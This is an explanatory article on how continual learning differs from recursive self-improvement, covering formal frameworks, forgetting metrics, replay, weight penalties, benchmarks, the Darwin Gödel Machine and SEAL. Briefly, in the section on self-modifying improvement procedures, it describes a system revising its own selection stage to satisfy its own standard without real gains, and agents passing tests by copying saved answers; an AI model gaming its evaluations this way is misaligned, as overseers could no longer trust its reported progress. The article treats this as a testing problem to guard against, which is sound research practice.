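In ordinary continual learning, U stays fixed while its results accumulate. Suppose an agent follows the rule "after each failed task, write one note". After a hundred failures it has a hundred notes, but it still responds to each failure by writing one note. Now suppose the agent changes the rule to "write one note, try it on an old task, and delete it if it doesn't help". From then on, the same failure produces a different harness state. If the new rule leads to better notes, the agent has become better at improving itself.

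The new rule affects the next update through s, because the harness holds the instructions for taking notes. The equation does not output U itself, so the paper describes recursive self-improvement as changing the "effective" U.

The case is harder when the model writes its own notes and training then makes it more capable. It will probably write better notes, even though nobody has changed the instructions. If it does, the improvement procedure, U, has improved under the definition used here, because the model is the part of U that generates the changes. One could also say that U is unchanged and only has better weights to work with. Showing that the procedure has improved takes separate evidence, since a model can get better at its tasks without getting better at writing notes. Pu and colleagues likewise advise identifying a shared component's effects on tasks and on updates separately.

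### An improvement procedure that acts on itself

Zhou and colleagues write the improvement procedure into their equation explicitly:

(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Θ is the weights, H the harness and D the store of experience and feedback, while k counts generations of the system. Φ is the improvement procedure, with one stage that adapts the harness, one that trains the weights and one that selects which changes to keep. Φ appears three times because it carries out the update, is one of the things it may update, and is part of the result, possibly in a new form. If Φₖ₊₁ always equals Φₖ, the equation describes much the same process as *Continual Learning Exam* does with a fixed U.

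If Φ can change itself, it can also revise the stage that decides what to keep. The revised stage could learn to satisfy its own standard without the robot getting any better. Zhou and colleagues therefore have an independent evaluator judge such revisions, using tasks and scoring that Φ cannot read, train on or modify.

The equation also doesn't guarantee that a new Φ is an improvement. Han and colleagues use "mechanistic recursion" for when a system revises its improvement process and goes on using the revision, and "improver gain" for when the revision makes later learning better. Recursive self-improvement, as defined here, needs both.

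Zhou and colleagues also compare neighbouring lines of research, including automated machine learning, in which software searches for the best model and training settings for each problem. The table below shows their comparison without the column on physical grounding, which matters only for robots.

| Line of work | System makes the changes | Later versions inherit them | Weights or harness change | Improvement procedure changes | Later improvements get better |
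|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Automated machine learning | Yes | No | Yes | In part | No |
| General frameworks for recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automated machine learning gets "no" for inheritance because the system it finds for one problem does not carry over to the next. It gets "in part" for the procedure because some versions use earlier problems to give later searches a better start.

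The entries describe what is typical. Designers of continual learning methods usually fix the update rule in advance, but a system that changes its update rule can still count as continual learning, and *Continual Learning Exam* fits recursive self-improvement into the same equation. The "yes" in the first column is also typical but not required, as the tax assistant shows. The last row should be read as what such frameworks call for, not what they have achieved. Zhou and colleagues themselves find that few works update the improvement procedure and fewer show that this made later improvements better.

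### Yampolskiy's three levels

In 2015, Yampolskiy sorted self-changing software into three levels. The lowest is self-modification, which changes a program's code without improving it. Computer viruses do this to hide from detection software.

The next level is self-improvement. A genetic algorithm, for instance, tunes a program's settings by breeding and selection against a known measure of success. The program performs better, but its underlying algorithm is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable, and the gains soon shrink. Yampolskiy puts "lifelong learning" and "metalearning" (learning how to learn) at this level. He notes Yudkowsky's term for it, "non-recursive optimization", in which one component optimises another. In the robot equation, this means Φ acts on Θ and H but never on itself.

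Recursive self-improvement is the top level. Such a system could repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one, with each version better than the original at optimising the next.

These levels describe how deeply software changes itself, so they leave out much of what matters for continual learning. If engineers write and install every update to the tax assistant, it doesn't fit any of the levels, even though it learns continually. A program at the middle level may or may not retain what it learned earlier.

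*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) attributes the scheme to Yampolskiy but renames its middle level from "weak self-improvement" to "weak RSI". The paper defines this level as better performance within a fixed algorithmic framework. It places virtually all current language models and agents there, and says that no deployed system has convincingly gone beyond it. The new label could easily mislead readers into thinking that today's agents already improve themselves recursively, if only a little.

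### Four combinations

Since a system can have either property without the other, there are four cases.

| | Does not improve itself recursively | Improves itself recursively |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not learn continually** | A chatbot with frozen weights that searches the web and saves nothing (real) | A maths assistant that keeps finding better ways to practise but loses its French along the way (hypothetical) |
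| **Learns continually** | A coding agent such as Codex, which stores memories and skills under predefined rules (real) | A tax assistant that learns new rules, keeps the old ones and gets better at finding and checking amendments (hypothetical) |

Codex belongs in its cell only to the extent that its new notes improve its later work without harming its existing abilities. The maths assistant that practises by a fixed method belongs in the left-hand column, in the lower row if it keeps its other abilities and the upper row otherwise.

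A system can both learn continually and improve recursively. Suppose the tax assistant finds in March that most of its errors came from overlooking transitional provisions, which keep an old rule in force for certain cases. It starts checking every amendment for them, and its later updates contain fewer errors. It is learning continually because it stays current and retains its knowledge of the older law, and it is improving recursively because it has improved the way it updates itself.

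Recursion without continual learning is the hardest case to find an example of. A system that improves itself recursively makes at least one lasting change, to its own procedure, and normally bases that change on experience. Such a system counts as a continual learner in the wide sense unless it loses earlier knowledge or skills, as the maths assistant loses its French.

In the narrow sense, continual learning means updating a model whose knowledge is out of date, which leaves more room for recursion without it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes STOP as a system that rewrites the code around a language model while the model itself stays fixed. Rewriting that code doesn't give the model information about recent events, so STOP may be a real example of recursion without continual learning in this sense. But according to the survey, systems of this kind may still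 generate and evaluate their changes by a fixed procedure. If STOP does, it would belong in the left-hand column.

### A network that learns its own learning rule

Researchers usually hand-design the rule that protects a network's old knowledge, such as a penalty on changing important weights. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) trained a network to find such a rule itself. This looks like a system that both learns continually and changes how it learns, so it is a good test of the boundary between continual learning and recursive self-improvement.

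The network receives labelled images from one task, A, and then from another, B. After each example, it changes its own weights. Call the weights W₀ at the start, W_A after the first task and W_AB after both. The researchers trained the network to reduce this total:

−log p(A; W_A) − log p(B; W_AB) − log p(A; W_AB)

Each p is the probability that the network, with the weights shown, gives to the correct label for a new image from that task. A low probability makes the total larger, so the first two terms penalise failing to learn each task when it comes up, and the last penalises forgetting A while learning B. Over many such sequences, training adjusted the starting weights W₀ until the network's way of changing itself did well on all three terms. When none of the methods could store old examples, the learned rule beat hand-designed ones on Split-MNIST, a standard test that presents handwritten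 digits in successive tasks. A comparison with methods built on pretrained models showed that the approach was still limited and needed scaling up.

This can reasonably be called recursive, because the network's weight matrix produces the target and learning rate for its own next change as well as its answers. Each change to the matrix therefore also affects how the next change will happen. Irie and colleagues call this "recursive self-modification". In the terms of *Continual Learning Exam*, the effective U can differ from one image to the next.

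The case against calling this recursive self-improvement is stronger. People chose the three-part objective and the outer training that optimises it, and the network can't change either. Pu and colleagues count metalearning as non-recursive for this reason. The definition used here is looser, but it still requires later improvements to be better. Irie and colleagues mention that one could measure whether earlier learning speeds up later learning, but focus on the standard measures of accuracy and forgetting. The network also returns to W₀ at the start of each sequence, so its changes persist across tasks only within that sequence. On this evidence, the network learns continually within a sequence, using a rule that it modifies, but recursive self-improvement hasn't been demonstrated.

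In *AutoHebb* (2026), an easier case, an outer training loop sets the network's fixed weights, its learning rate and the rate at which changes decay. During an episode, feedback changes other connections under those settings. The outer loop has improved how the network learns, but the network does not improve the outer loop in turn.

The term "metalearning" covers too many methods to show whether a system is recursively self-improving. Han and colleagues contrast MAML, which learns a good starting point for a fixed rule of adaptation, with learned optimisers, in which training produces the update rule itself. A learned optimiser is closer to recursive self-improvement, but it qualifies only if the system itself revises the rule and later learning benefits.

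### Successor models and the meaning of "self"

When a model helps to train its successor, the old model doesn't change. If the system in question is the old model, it hasn't improved itself. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to the wider use of "recursive self-improvement" largely for this reason, while the programmer Simon Willison uses the term specifically for AI systems that help train their successors. The term has spread widely. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared the vocabulary of publications since Good's and found that "recursive self-improvement" was one of the few terms that writers reused after it was coined.

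Yampolskiy pointed out that even when a program rewrites itself in place, most of the original code may be gone after enough rounds, which leaves it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, so a successor would qualify.

He was less willing to call it self-improvement when people do part of the work, because human scientists use better software to build better AI but stay the same themselves. He called this "indirect" recursive improvement and reserved "direct" for a system that makes all the modifications itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more open to mixed arrangements but calls for specifying how much humans are involved and where. It also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not demonstrate recursion, since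 a better component may not make the whole arrangement better at research.

Specifying which system is improving resolves much of the confusion. A laboratory, including its staff, models and computers, can improve itself recursively if each new model makes the laboratory better at producing the next. The "self" is then the laboratory, and its improvement is little evidence of what the models could do alone. A line of models could also count as the system if the models design and run the training that produces their successors. Training each successor on recent data would keep the laboratory's service more current, but it would not make any one model a continual learner.

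It remains to ask what the old model contributed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has a notation for this, in which J is a score, L a learner and P the procedure that trains it:

| Comparison | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J(L′) > J(L) | The changed learner performs better |
| J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)) | Something retained, A, helps the same procedure train a later learner |
| J(P′) > J(P) | The changed procedure trains better learners |

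The paper compares procedures that start from the same learner, L₀, and have matched resources, so P′ cannot outperform the others by starting from a better model or using more computing power.

Suppose the old model writes practice problems, and training on them makes the successor better. The problems are A, and the training procedure is unchanged. If the old model instead finds a training method that produces a better model from the same starting learner and budget, it has improved P. The two are harder to separate once the successor designs the training. A successor made more capable by better practice problems may find better training methods, so a gain in one model's abilities could lead to a gain in the procedure that produces the next.

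## Checking whether a system learns continually

Suppose a company claims that its tax assistant has learned this month's rule changes. A test of the claim would have to show four things:

- The assistant answers questions about the new rules that it got wrong before the update.
- It still answers them in a new session, when nobody has pasted the rules into its context window.
- It handles the unchanged rules, and the rest of its work, as well as it did before.
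- What it learned helps with later work, such as a case that combines a new rule with an old one.

The tester should turn off web search for the second check, or the assistant could pass it by looking up the rules. A system that passes only the first three checks could still meet the definition of continual learning, but facts it can only recite are of limited use.

The third check, whether the system has kept its old skills, is the easiest to leave out because the new answers don't show what it has lost. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI for robots and other machines, recommends measuring both gains on new tasks and retention of old skills. It also calls for regression tests, which rerun the old tests on the new version, whenever the weights change.

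### Average accuracy and forgetting

Researchers usually train a model on a sequence of tasks and retest it on the earlier ones as they go. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and let T be the number of tasks. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, give two standard measures:

average accuracy = (1/T) × Σ a(T, j), summed over all T tasks

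backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], summed over every task except the last

Average accuracy is the final model's average score across all the tasks it has trained on. Backward transfer measures how much the model's score on each earlier task has changed since it finished training on that task. It is negative when the model has become worse at earlier tasks and positive when later training has improved its performance on them. Forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed.

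In an invented example, a network scores 90% on task 1. After training on task 2, it scores 85% on task 2 but only 72% on task 1. Its average accuracy is (72 + 85) / 2 = 78.5%, and its forgetting is 90 − 72 = 18 points. If the training on task 2 also includes old examples from task 1, a method called replay, the final scores are 86% on task 1 and 83% on task 2.

| | Task 1, before task 2 | Task 1, after task 2 | Task 2 | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
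|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90 | 72 | 85 | 78.5 | 18 |
| Training with replay | 90 | 86 | 83 | 84.5 | 4 |
| No training on task 2 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0 |

With replay, the network scores 2 points lower on the new task and 14 points higher on the old one than it does without replay. The last row shows a network that stopped learning after task 1 and performs at chance on the yes-or-no questions of task 2. Its forgetting score is perfect, so forgetting scores mean little without a measure of what the model learned.

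Neither formula covers the fourth check, whether earlier learning helps with later work. Testers can measure this by testing the model on a task before training it on that task, or by comparing it with a model that starts fresh. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated drivers trained on four parking tasks in turn, with 500,000 steps per task. While training on perpendicular parking, they also improved slightly at parking at a 25-degree angle, before training on it. When training switched to the angled spaces, drivers using two of the learning algorithms, PPO and Drama, lost much of their ability to park perpendicularly.

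The results also depend on which tasks are used and in what order. *InCLAD* (2026), a set of tests for systems that spot defects in factory products, used several orderings and found that performance depended on the structure of the sequence as well as the design of the detector. A forgetting score from one sequence is therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform on another.

### Replay

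To use replay, developers save some examples from task 1 in a buffer and mix them into the training data for task 2. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the total error on both tasks, which discourages changes that help with task 2 but ruin task 1. In the parking study, a third algorithm, SAC, kept its old skill for as long as its buffer held enough samples from the earlier tasks.

Replay also works on language models. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to turn written requests about computing resources into formal objectives, one family of requests after another. Without protection against forgetting, the model began to leave out required clauses and invent settings. On one of the two sequences, it did no better than a program that copied the answer from the most similar training example.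 Replay held forgetting to 0.07 or less on the study's scale and brought the model's performance close to that of a model trained on all the families together. This was a single small model, but Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *FOREVER* that their version of replay consistently reduced forgetting in language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters.

This method requires storing the old examples, which takes up space and may violate privacy rules. Some developers instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old data, but they then have to build and maintain another model.

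### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs no old examples once it has finished with a task. It estimates how much each weight matters to task A, then makes the important weights expensive to change during training on task B. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on task A. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information and is large when a small change to that weight would greatly alter the model's predictions on task A. The developers choose λ, which sets how strongly to protect old knowledge.

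Suppose λ is 1 and training on task B would move two weights by 0.5 each. If F is 10 for the first weight, moving it adds ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the total. If F is 0.1 for the second, moving it adds only 0.0125. Training will mostly change the second weight and leave the first near its old value.

The importance estimates are accurate only near the old weights, and they treat each weight separately, although a network's abilities depend on combinations of weights. Protecting weights also leaves less room for new learning, a drawback that Janetzky and colleagues consider typical of methods that restrict changes to weights. Learning without Forgetting instead penalises changes in the model's outputs, and gradient projection memory steers each update away from directions that earlier tasks use.

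### Sparse and added parameters

Developers can also freeze the existing network, add a small module for each new task and train only that module. The old weights cannot change, so the old abilities survive as long as the system uses the right module for each task. But the network grows with every task, and many such methods work only if someone specifies which task the system is doing. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, recent work often starts from a large pretrained model and adds only a small set of parameters for each task.

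Sparse updating avoids this growth. Developers train only the few weights most relevant to the new material, preferably ones that matter little to older abilities. How well this limits forgetting depends on how well they choose the weights, because one that seems unused may matter for an ability nobody tested.

In Google's Nested Learning (2025), parts of one network change at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. The brain has a comparable arrangement in which, according to Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts gradually. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Google's prototype did well on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and finding details in long texts. None of these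 tests measures whether the model can still do an old task after training on a new one, and Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

### Memory in the harness

An agent with frozen weights keeps what it learns as notes in its harness, so new learning cannot overwrite the model's own abilities. The agent can still forget by deleting a useful note, failing to retrieve it, or following a new instruction that makes it worse at tasks it used to do well.

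*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) shows this with a model that makes forecasts by following written guidance. Guidance developed on data from 2024 still helped with commodity prices and exchange rates in 2025 and 2026, but it failed on web-search trends after the pattern in that data changed. The researchers had the model revise the guidance up to four times and adopted a revision only if it did better on data they had held back. The new guidance fixed the search forecasts but made some other forecasts slightly worse. Using it only for the search data avoided most of that decline and gave the best result on the final test.

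Forgetting is unusually easy to inspect here because comparing the old and new text shows which rules are gone, whereas nobody can read a change to billions of weights this way.

### Frequent retraining at Cursor

Some companies update the weights so often that a product seems to learn while people use it. In a September 2025 blog post, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described doing this with Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor trains Tab on whether users accept or ignore each suggestion, which makes the model more likely to offer the kind they accept. It then releases the updated model and collects reactions to that version, repeating the process several times a day. Cursor said that one resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

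Each version's weights are frozen while it is in use, so the learning happens in the pipeline that produces the next version. The acceptance rate shows that the updates made the product more useful at the time. It is a poor measure of retention, because the overall rate could rise even if the model got worse at a rarely used programming language. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks in many languages after each update would catch this.

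### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Factories use predictive maintenance to work out from sensor data when a machine will need attention. The model has to keep learning, because the data change as conditions and processes change. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a system for such data that replays selected parts of the old data alongside the new. But manufacturers often cannot keep the old data because of its volume, data governance rules or the limits of their systems.

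Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in a later version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tackle this problem with a method called ReCL, which recovers approximate training examples from the network's own weights. The 2024 version explains how. When certain kinds of network finish training, their weights are close to a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. (A gradient describes how the network's output would change with each weight.) ReCL starts with random inputs xᵢ and adjusts them, along with coefficients λᵢ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

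‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

Here θ is the trained weights and ∇Φ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to them. As the sum approaches the real weights, the inputs come to resemble the old training data. ReCL trains on these inputs together with the new data, so it is a form of replay that needs no stored examples. It can also be combined with other methods, including elastic weight consolidation.

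The researchers tested ReCL on public image collections and a public industrial dataset. They then tested it at Bosch on data from a high-volume precision-machining process and on streaming data from machines. They report large gains in all these tests. The method may not satisfy data governance rules, however, because a company that must delete old data may not be allowed to reconstruct it from a model.

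This is continual learning without self-improvement. The new information comes from the machines, the changes last, and the method is designed to preserve what the network learned earlier. The network supplies the material for its own replay, but people designed the procedure that extracts and uses it. The network doesn't propose changes to itself or evaluate whether to keep them, and the procedure stays the same from one update to the next.

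### Learning invented future events

To test whether a language model has learned a fact, researchers need a fact it did not already know. Recent news works only until newer models have trained on it. Some tests instead use false claims, such as that the United Kingdom is in Oceania. But these contradict much else in the model's training data, including facts about British teams in European football, so a wrong answer may result from the contradiction rather than a failure to learn.

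*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents ParallelEvents, a test built on plausible invented events from 2030 to 2035, covering elections, tournaments, natural disasters, new cities and economic crises. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Zhejiang University had language models draft the events, then checked them by hand and edited about 35% of the people, places and other items in them. The events have to be consistent, so a typhoon's wind speed must fit its severity and no two disasters can strike the same place at once. Some questions require a single fact and others a chain of several. The hardest are about consequences that the data do not state, such as an event's effect on the economy.

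They also developed a training method called Synapse, in which a larger model, GPT-4.1, writes the training material for a smaller one:

1. GPT-4.1 turns the new facts into news articles of about 1,000 words, and the smaller model trains on them.
2. It writes questions about the events, each with a good answer that includes the reasoning and a bad one that is outdated, invented or needlessly says "I don't know". Training makes the good answers more likely than the bad ones.
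3. It adds questions that nobody could answer from the facts, for which declining is the good answer.
4. The researchers mix in general questions and answers, which make up half of the material for this question training, to protect the model's existing abilities.

The last step serves much the same purpose as replay, although the general examples need not come from the model's original training data.

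The researchers inserted 542 facts into three small models. They compared Synapse with methods that put facts in the context window without changing the weights.

| Model | Correct with facts in the context window | Correct after Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 74% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 79% |

Putting the facts in context worked better for simple recall, with 91% of answers correct, but only 33% of answers about consequences were correct. Synapse did much better on consequences but was weaker on exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Also giving it ten retrieved facts removed that weakness. This suggests training a tax assistant on the substance of a reform and having it look up the exact rates.

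Zheng and colleagues also checked what the models had lost. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding general-knowledge exam, Llama's score fell from 44.5% to 40.4% after training on the events alone, but only to 43.8% with the general examples mixed in. The general examples helped Olmo less, as its score fell from 40.9% to 35.5% without them and to 37.4% with them.

The risk was much greater when new facts replaced ones the model already knew. After Llama was trained on 100 false edits from an existing test, its accuracy on questions that the edits should not have affected fell from 54% to 10%. When the training also included questions about unchanged facts, accuracy fell only to 52%, and the model learned the edits better. Real amendments also replace old facts, so a tax assistant may have this problem more than the ParallelEvents results suggest.

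Synapse does fairly well on all four checks. The models learned the facts and kept them in their weights, mostly preserved their other abilities, and could use the facts in questions unlike those in training. But the researchers inserted each set of facts all at once. They found that accuracy declined as the set grew, though Synapse lost only 1.2% between 542 and 1,536 facts. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) claims that its method, RILKE, stays accurate across 1,000 edits. A single large update is still different from twelve monthly ones, where each round of training could damage what earlier rounds added.

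### The Continual Learning Exam

Synapse changes a model's weights, but most agents in use today can learn only through their harness. *Continual Learning Exam* tests such agents on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 jobs, from accounting to chip design. Each task is a series of five assignments, or levels, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next.

In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor core. It has to:

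1. find out which later bug fixes affect the chip;
2. use that list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings;
3. adapt the fixes to the old core and show that nothing else has changed;
4. check which security fixes matter and keep the earlier repairs working;
5. write notices for customers who bought the faulty chips.

The agents work with real files and simulated applications such as email and shared drives. Another AI model grades the work against a hidden checklist averaging 27 items per level, and a submission passes only if it satisfies every item. In a sample, the grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items. At that rate, they would disagree on nearly one item per level on average, and one wrongly failed item is enough to end a ladder.

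Every agent goes through all 120 ladders in the same order. The weights stay frozen, and the harness keeps its memories and skills from one ladder to the next. In the first trial, the agent gets one submission per level. In the second, an agent that fails is told which broad category of the checklist it failed on, but not which items, and may revise its work once.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, including these:

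| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and one revision | Whole ladders passed, feedback and one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

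The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. Across all 17 combinations, feedback and a revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

### Separating learning from ability

These scores show that the work is hard, but they are much weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that continual learning is hard for today's agents. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would pass the first level of 75% of ladders, the second of 56% (0.75²), and all five of 24% (0.75⁵). Overall it would pass about 46% of levels, close to the best system's 47.7%. Because levels that an agent never reaches count as failures, scores fall steeply at higher levels even if the agent does equally well on every assignment it attempts.

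Later levels depend on earlier ones, so an agent that passes all five must be using its previous work. It may be rereading its old report, as a new employee could, because the files and application records from earlier levels remain available throughout a ladder. That ability is useful, but passing all five levels doesn't show that the agent itself retained anything.

The 5.3-point gain could also have several sources. An agent may have used the feedback, or it may have succeeded just by trying again, and any success opens further levels that it can pass with abilities it already had. A second submission without feedback would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempt. Even if the gain came entirely from feedback, the agent might have corrected one piece of work without learning anything lasting. With Qwen3.8-Max, for instance, feedback and revision raised the pass rates on the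 first three levels but not on the last two.

The choice of harness made a large difference. When they could revise, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory could explain this, but so could better handling of files and tools.

A fairer test of learning would run each agent twice, once as before and once with its harness reset before every ladder. The model, tasks, feedback and budget would stay the same, so any difference would come from what the agent carried over from earlier ladders. If the best system scored 46% with resets, for example, retained knowledge would account for less than 2 of its 47.7 points. The exam's designers describe this comparison as a separate experiment from those in their main results.

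*Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a similar control, running agents with frozen weights both with and without memory. The agents get no hint of the right answer while they work. Afterwards they receive either just a success-or-failure verdict or, if they failed, the correct sequence of actions. If an agent with memory does better on later tasks than the same model without it, the agent has learned something from the feedback.

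A reset would still not reveal forgetting. The main run of the Continual Learning Exam goes through each ladder only once, so there is no later score to compare with the first score. Notes from the hundredth ladder could make an agent worse at the kind of work it did in the first ladder, and the results would not show it. The exam allows testers to repeat parts of a ladder, so they could give the agent some early assignments again at the end. They would have to remove its saved answers first, or it could pass by copying them.

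## Checking whether a system improves itself, and whether the improvement is recursive

A tax assistant could pass every check on its learning without having improved itself. To show self-improvement, a company would need evidence that its system became more capable and that the system itself made the change. To show that the improvement is recursive, the company would also have to compare the system's old way of improving itself with its new one.

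### A test for self-improvement

A system has improved itself if it changed itself, kept the change, and then scored higher on tasks that it had not seen before and could not alter. Otherwise, it could raise its score by memorising the answers or making the tasks easier.

Suppose a coding agent solves 50 out of 100 hidden tasks. It then works through some practice tasks, rewrites part of its harness, keeps the new version and solves 56 of the same 100 tasks. The gain could be luck, since the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The tester should compare the two versions task by task. If the new version solved six tasks that the old one had failed and lost none, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 2% of the time. If it gained 20 tasks and lost 14, the net gain would still be six, but chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 20%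 of the time.

Testers sometimes have to add new tasks to the hidden set, and then old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Zhou and colleagues recommend either retesting the earlier versions on the larger set or comparing all versions on a subset that never changes.

### A test for recursion

Suppose the coding agent goes through two more rounds of practice, and its score rises from 56 to 60 and then to 62. It has improved three times in a row, which may look like recursion.

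But an agent with a fixed improvement procedure could produce the same scores. If it started with twelve faults that each made it fail one task, the same search could find the six easiest in the first round, four more in the second and the last two in the third. Growing gains would not have shown that the improvement was recursive, because a fixed procedure can achieve more each round if it gets more computing power. Shrinking gains do not rule out recursion, because the agent may have improved its procedure while the remaining faults became harder to find.

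A matched comparison can separate these possibilities. Suppose the agent has revised the way it proposes and tests changes to itself. The tester takes two copies of the agent as it was when it scored 50, then applies the old procedure to one and the revised procedure to the other. Both procedures get the same practice data and number of trial runs.

| Improvement procedure | Score at the start | Score at the end | Gain |
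|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Revised | 50 | 59 | 9 |

The extra 3 points are evidence of recursion if the agent revised the procedure, but not if an engineer did.

Both procedures must start from the same baseline because the first gains in score are often the easiest. The data must match because the agent may have saved solutions from earlier rounds, which could raise its score even if its procedure were no better. Without equal budgets, the revised procedure could do better just by trying more changes.

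One run of each procedure is rarely enough to compare them. Suppose the gains from two procedures differ by 3 points, and each procedure's gain has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, which is larger than the difference. With ten runs each, it falls to about 1.3 points.

The comparison also leaves out the effort of finding the revised procedure. If the agent spent a thousand trial runs looking for it, many later rounds might pass before the extra gains made up for those runs. An improvement can therefore be recursive and still not be worth the effort.

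Zhou and colleagues build this comparison into a six-level scale for robots. At L1, a robot improves itself at a single task by a fixed procedure, and at L2 it also changes the procedure. L3 and L4 are the corresponding levels for robots that improve across several tasks. L5 requires controlled evidence from an independent evaluator that later improvement has become more effective. A robot could therefore keep revising its procedure and remain at L4, either because the revisions didn't make later improvement more effective or because nobody had tested whether they did.

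### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with tests. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the weights of its language model stay frozen.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* describes how the system keeps an archive of earlier versions of the agent. In each round, the system selects one version, diagnoses what went wrong in its work and has that version edit its own code in response. An evaluation then determines whether the new version enters the archive. Any archived version can become the parent of a new one, so the versions form a branching tree, and a later round can return to an old version if its more recent descendants have stopped improving.

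The developers reported that the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent made and kept the changes, so this is self-improvement. But the search also uses coding tests to choose which versions to keep, and a score on those tests may overstate the gain. Tasks that played no part in the search would give a fairer measure.

There is also some evidence of recursion. The agent that solves coding problems also edits its own code, so getting better at solving problems could make it better at improving itself. The developers compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and the full system did significantly better. This comes close to a matched comparison, but the two systems soon have different archives to work from, so comparing whole runs doesn't isolate the benefit of any one revision.

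An agent that is good at coding won't necessarily produce good successors. A related system, HGM, therefore chooses which branches to pursue based on how well an agent's descendants perform.

People designed much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement procedure, including the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the system can't change those parts. It also doesn't learn continually in the narrow sense, because the search takes place before anyone uses the finished agent, and practising on a fixed set of coding problems doesn't update the model's knowledge of the world.

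### SEAL

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) changes the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training material, called a "self-edit". According to MIT News, the model can also choose how fast it learns from the material and how many times it trains on it.

The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes the method's two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes that restate its facts or state what they imply. For a passage about an old city, the notes might cover its location, age and cultural role. The system trains the model on the notes, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

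The outer loop teaches the model to write better notes, called self-edits. The model writes several self-edits, and the system keeps those that lead to better answers. The system then trains the model on the ones it kept, which makes the model more likely to write similar notes.

The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Before learning the passages, it answered about 33% of the questions correctly, and training directly on the text barely helped. Training on notes that the model wrote before going through the outer loop raised its score to about 40%, and training on notes it wrote afterward raised it to 47%.

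SEAL can count as continual learning because the inner loop takes facts from outside the model and stores them in the model's weights. It can also count as self-improvement because the model helps produce lasting changes that make it better at learning from text. The inner loop would teach the tax assistant about a new allowance, while the outer loop would teach it that notes on who qualifies for an allowance are more useful than notes that repeat the wording of the law.

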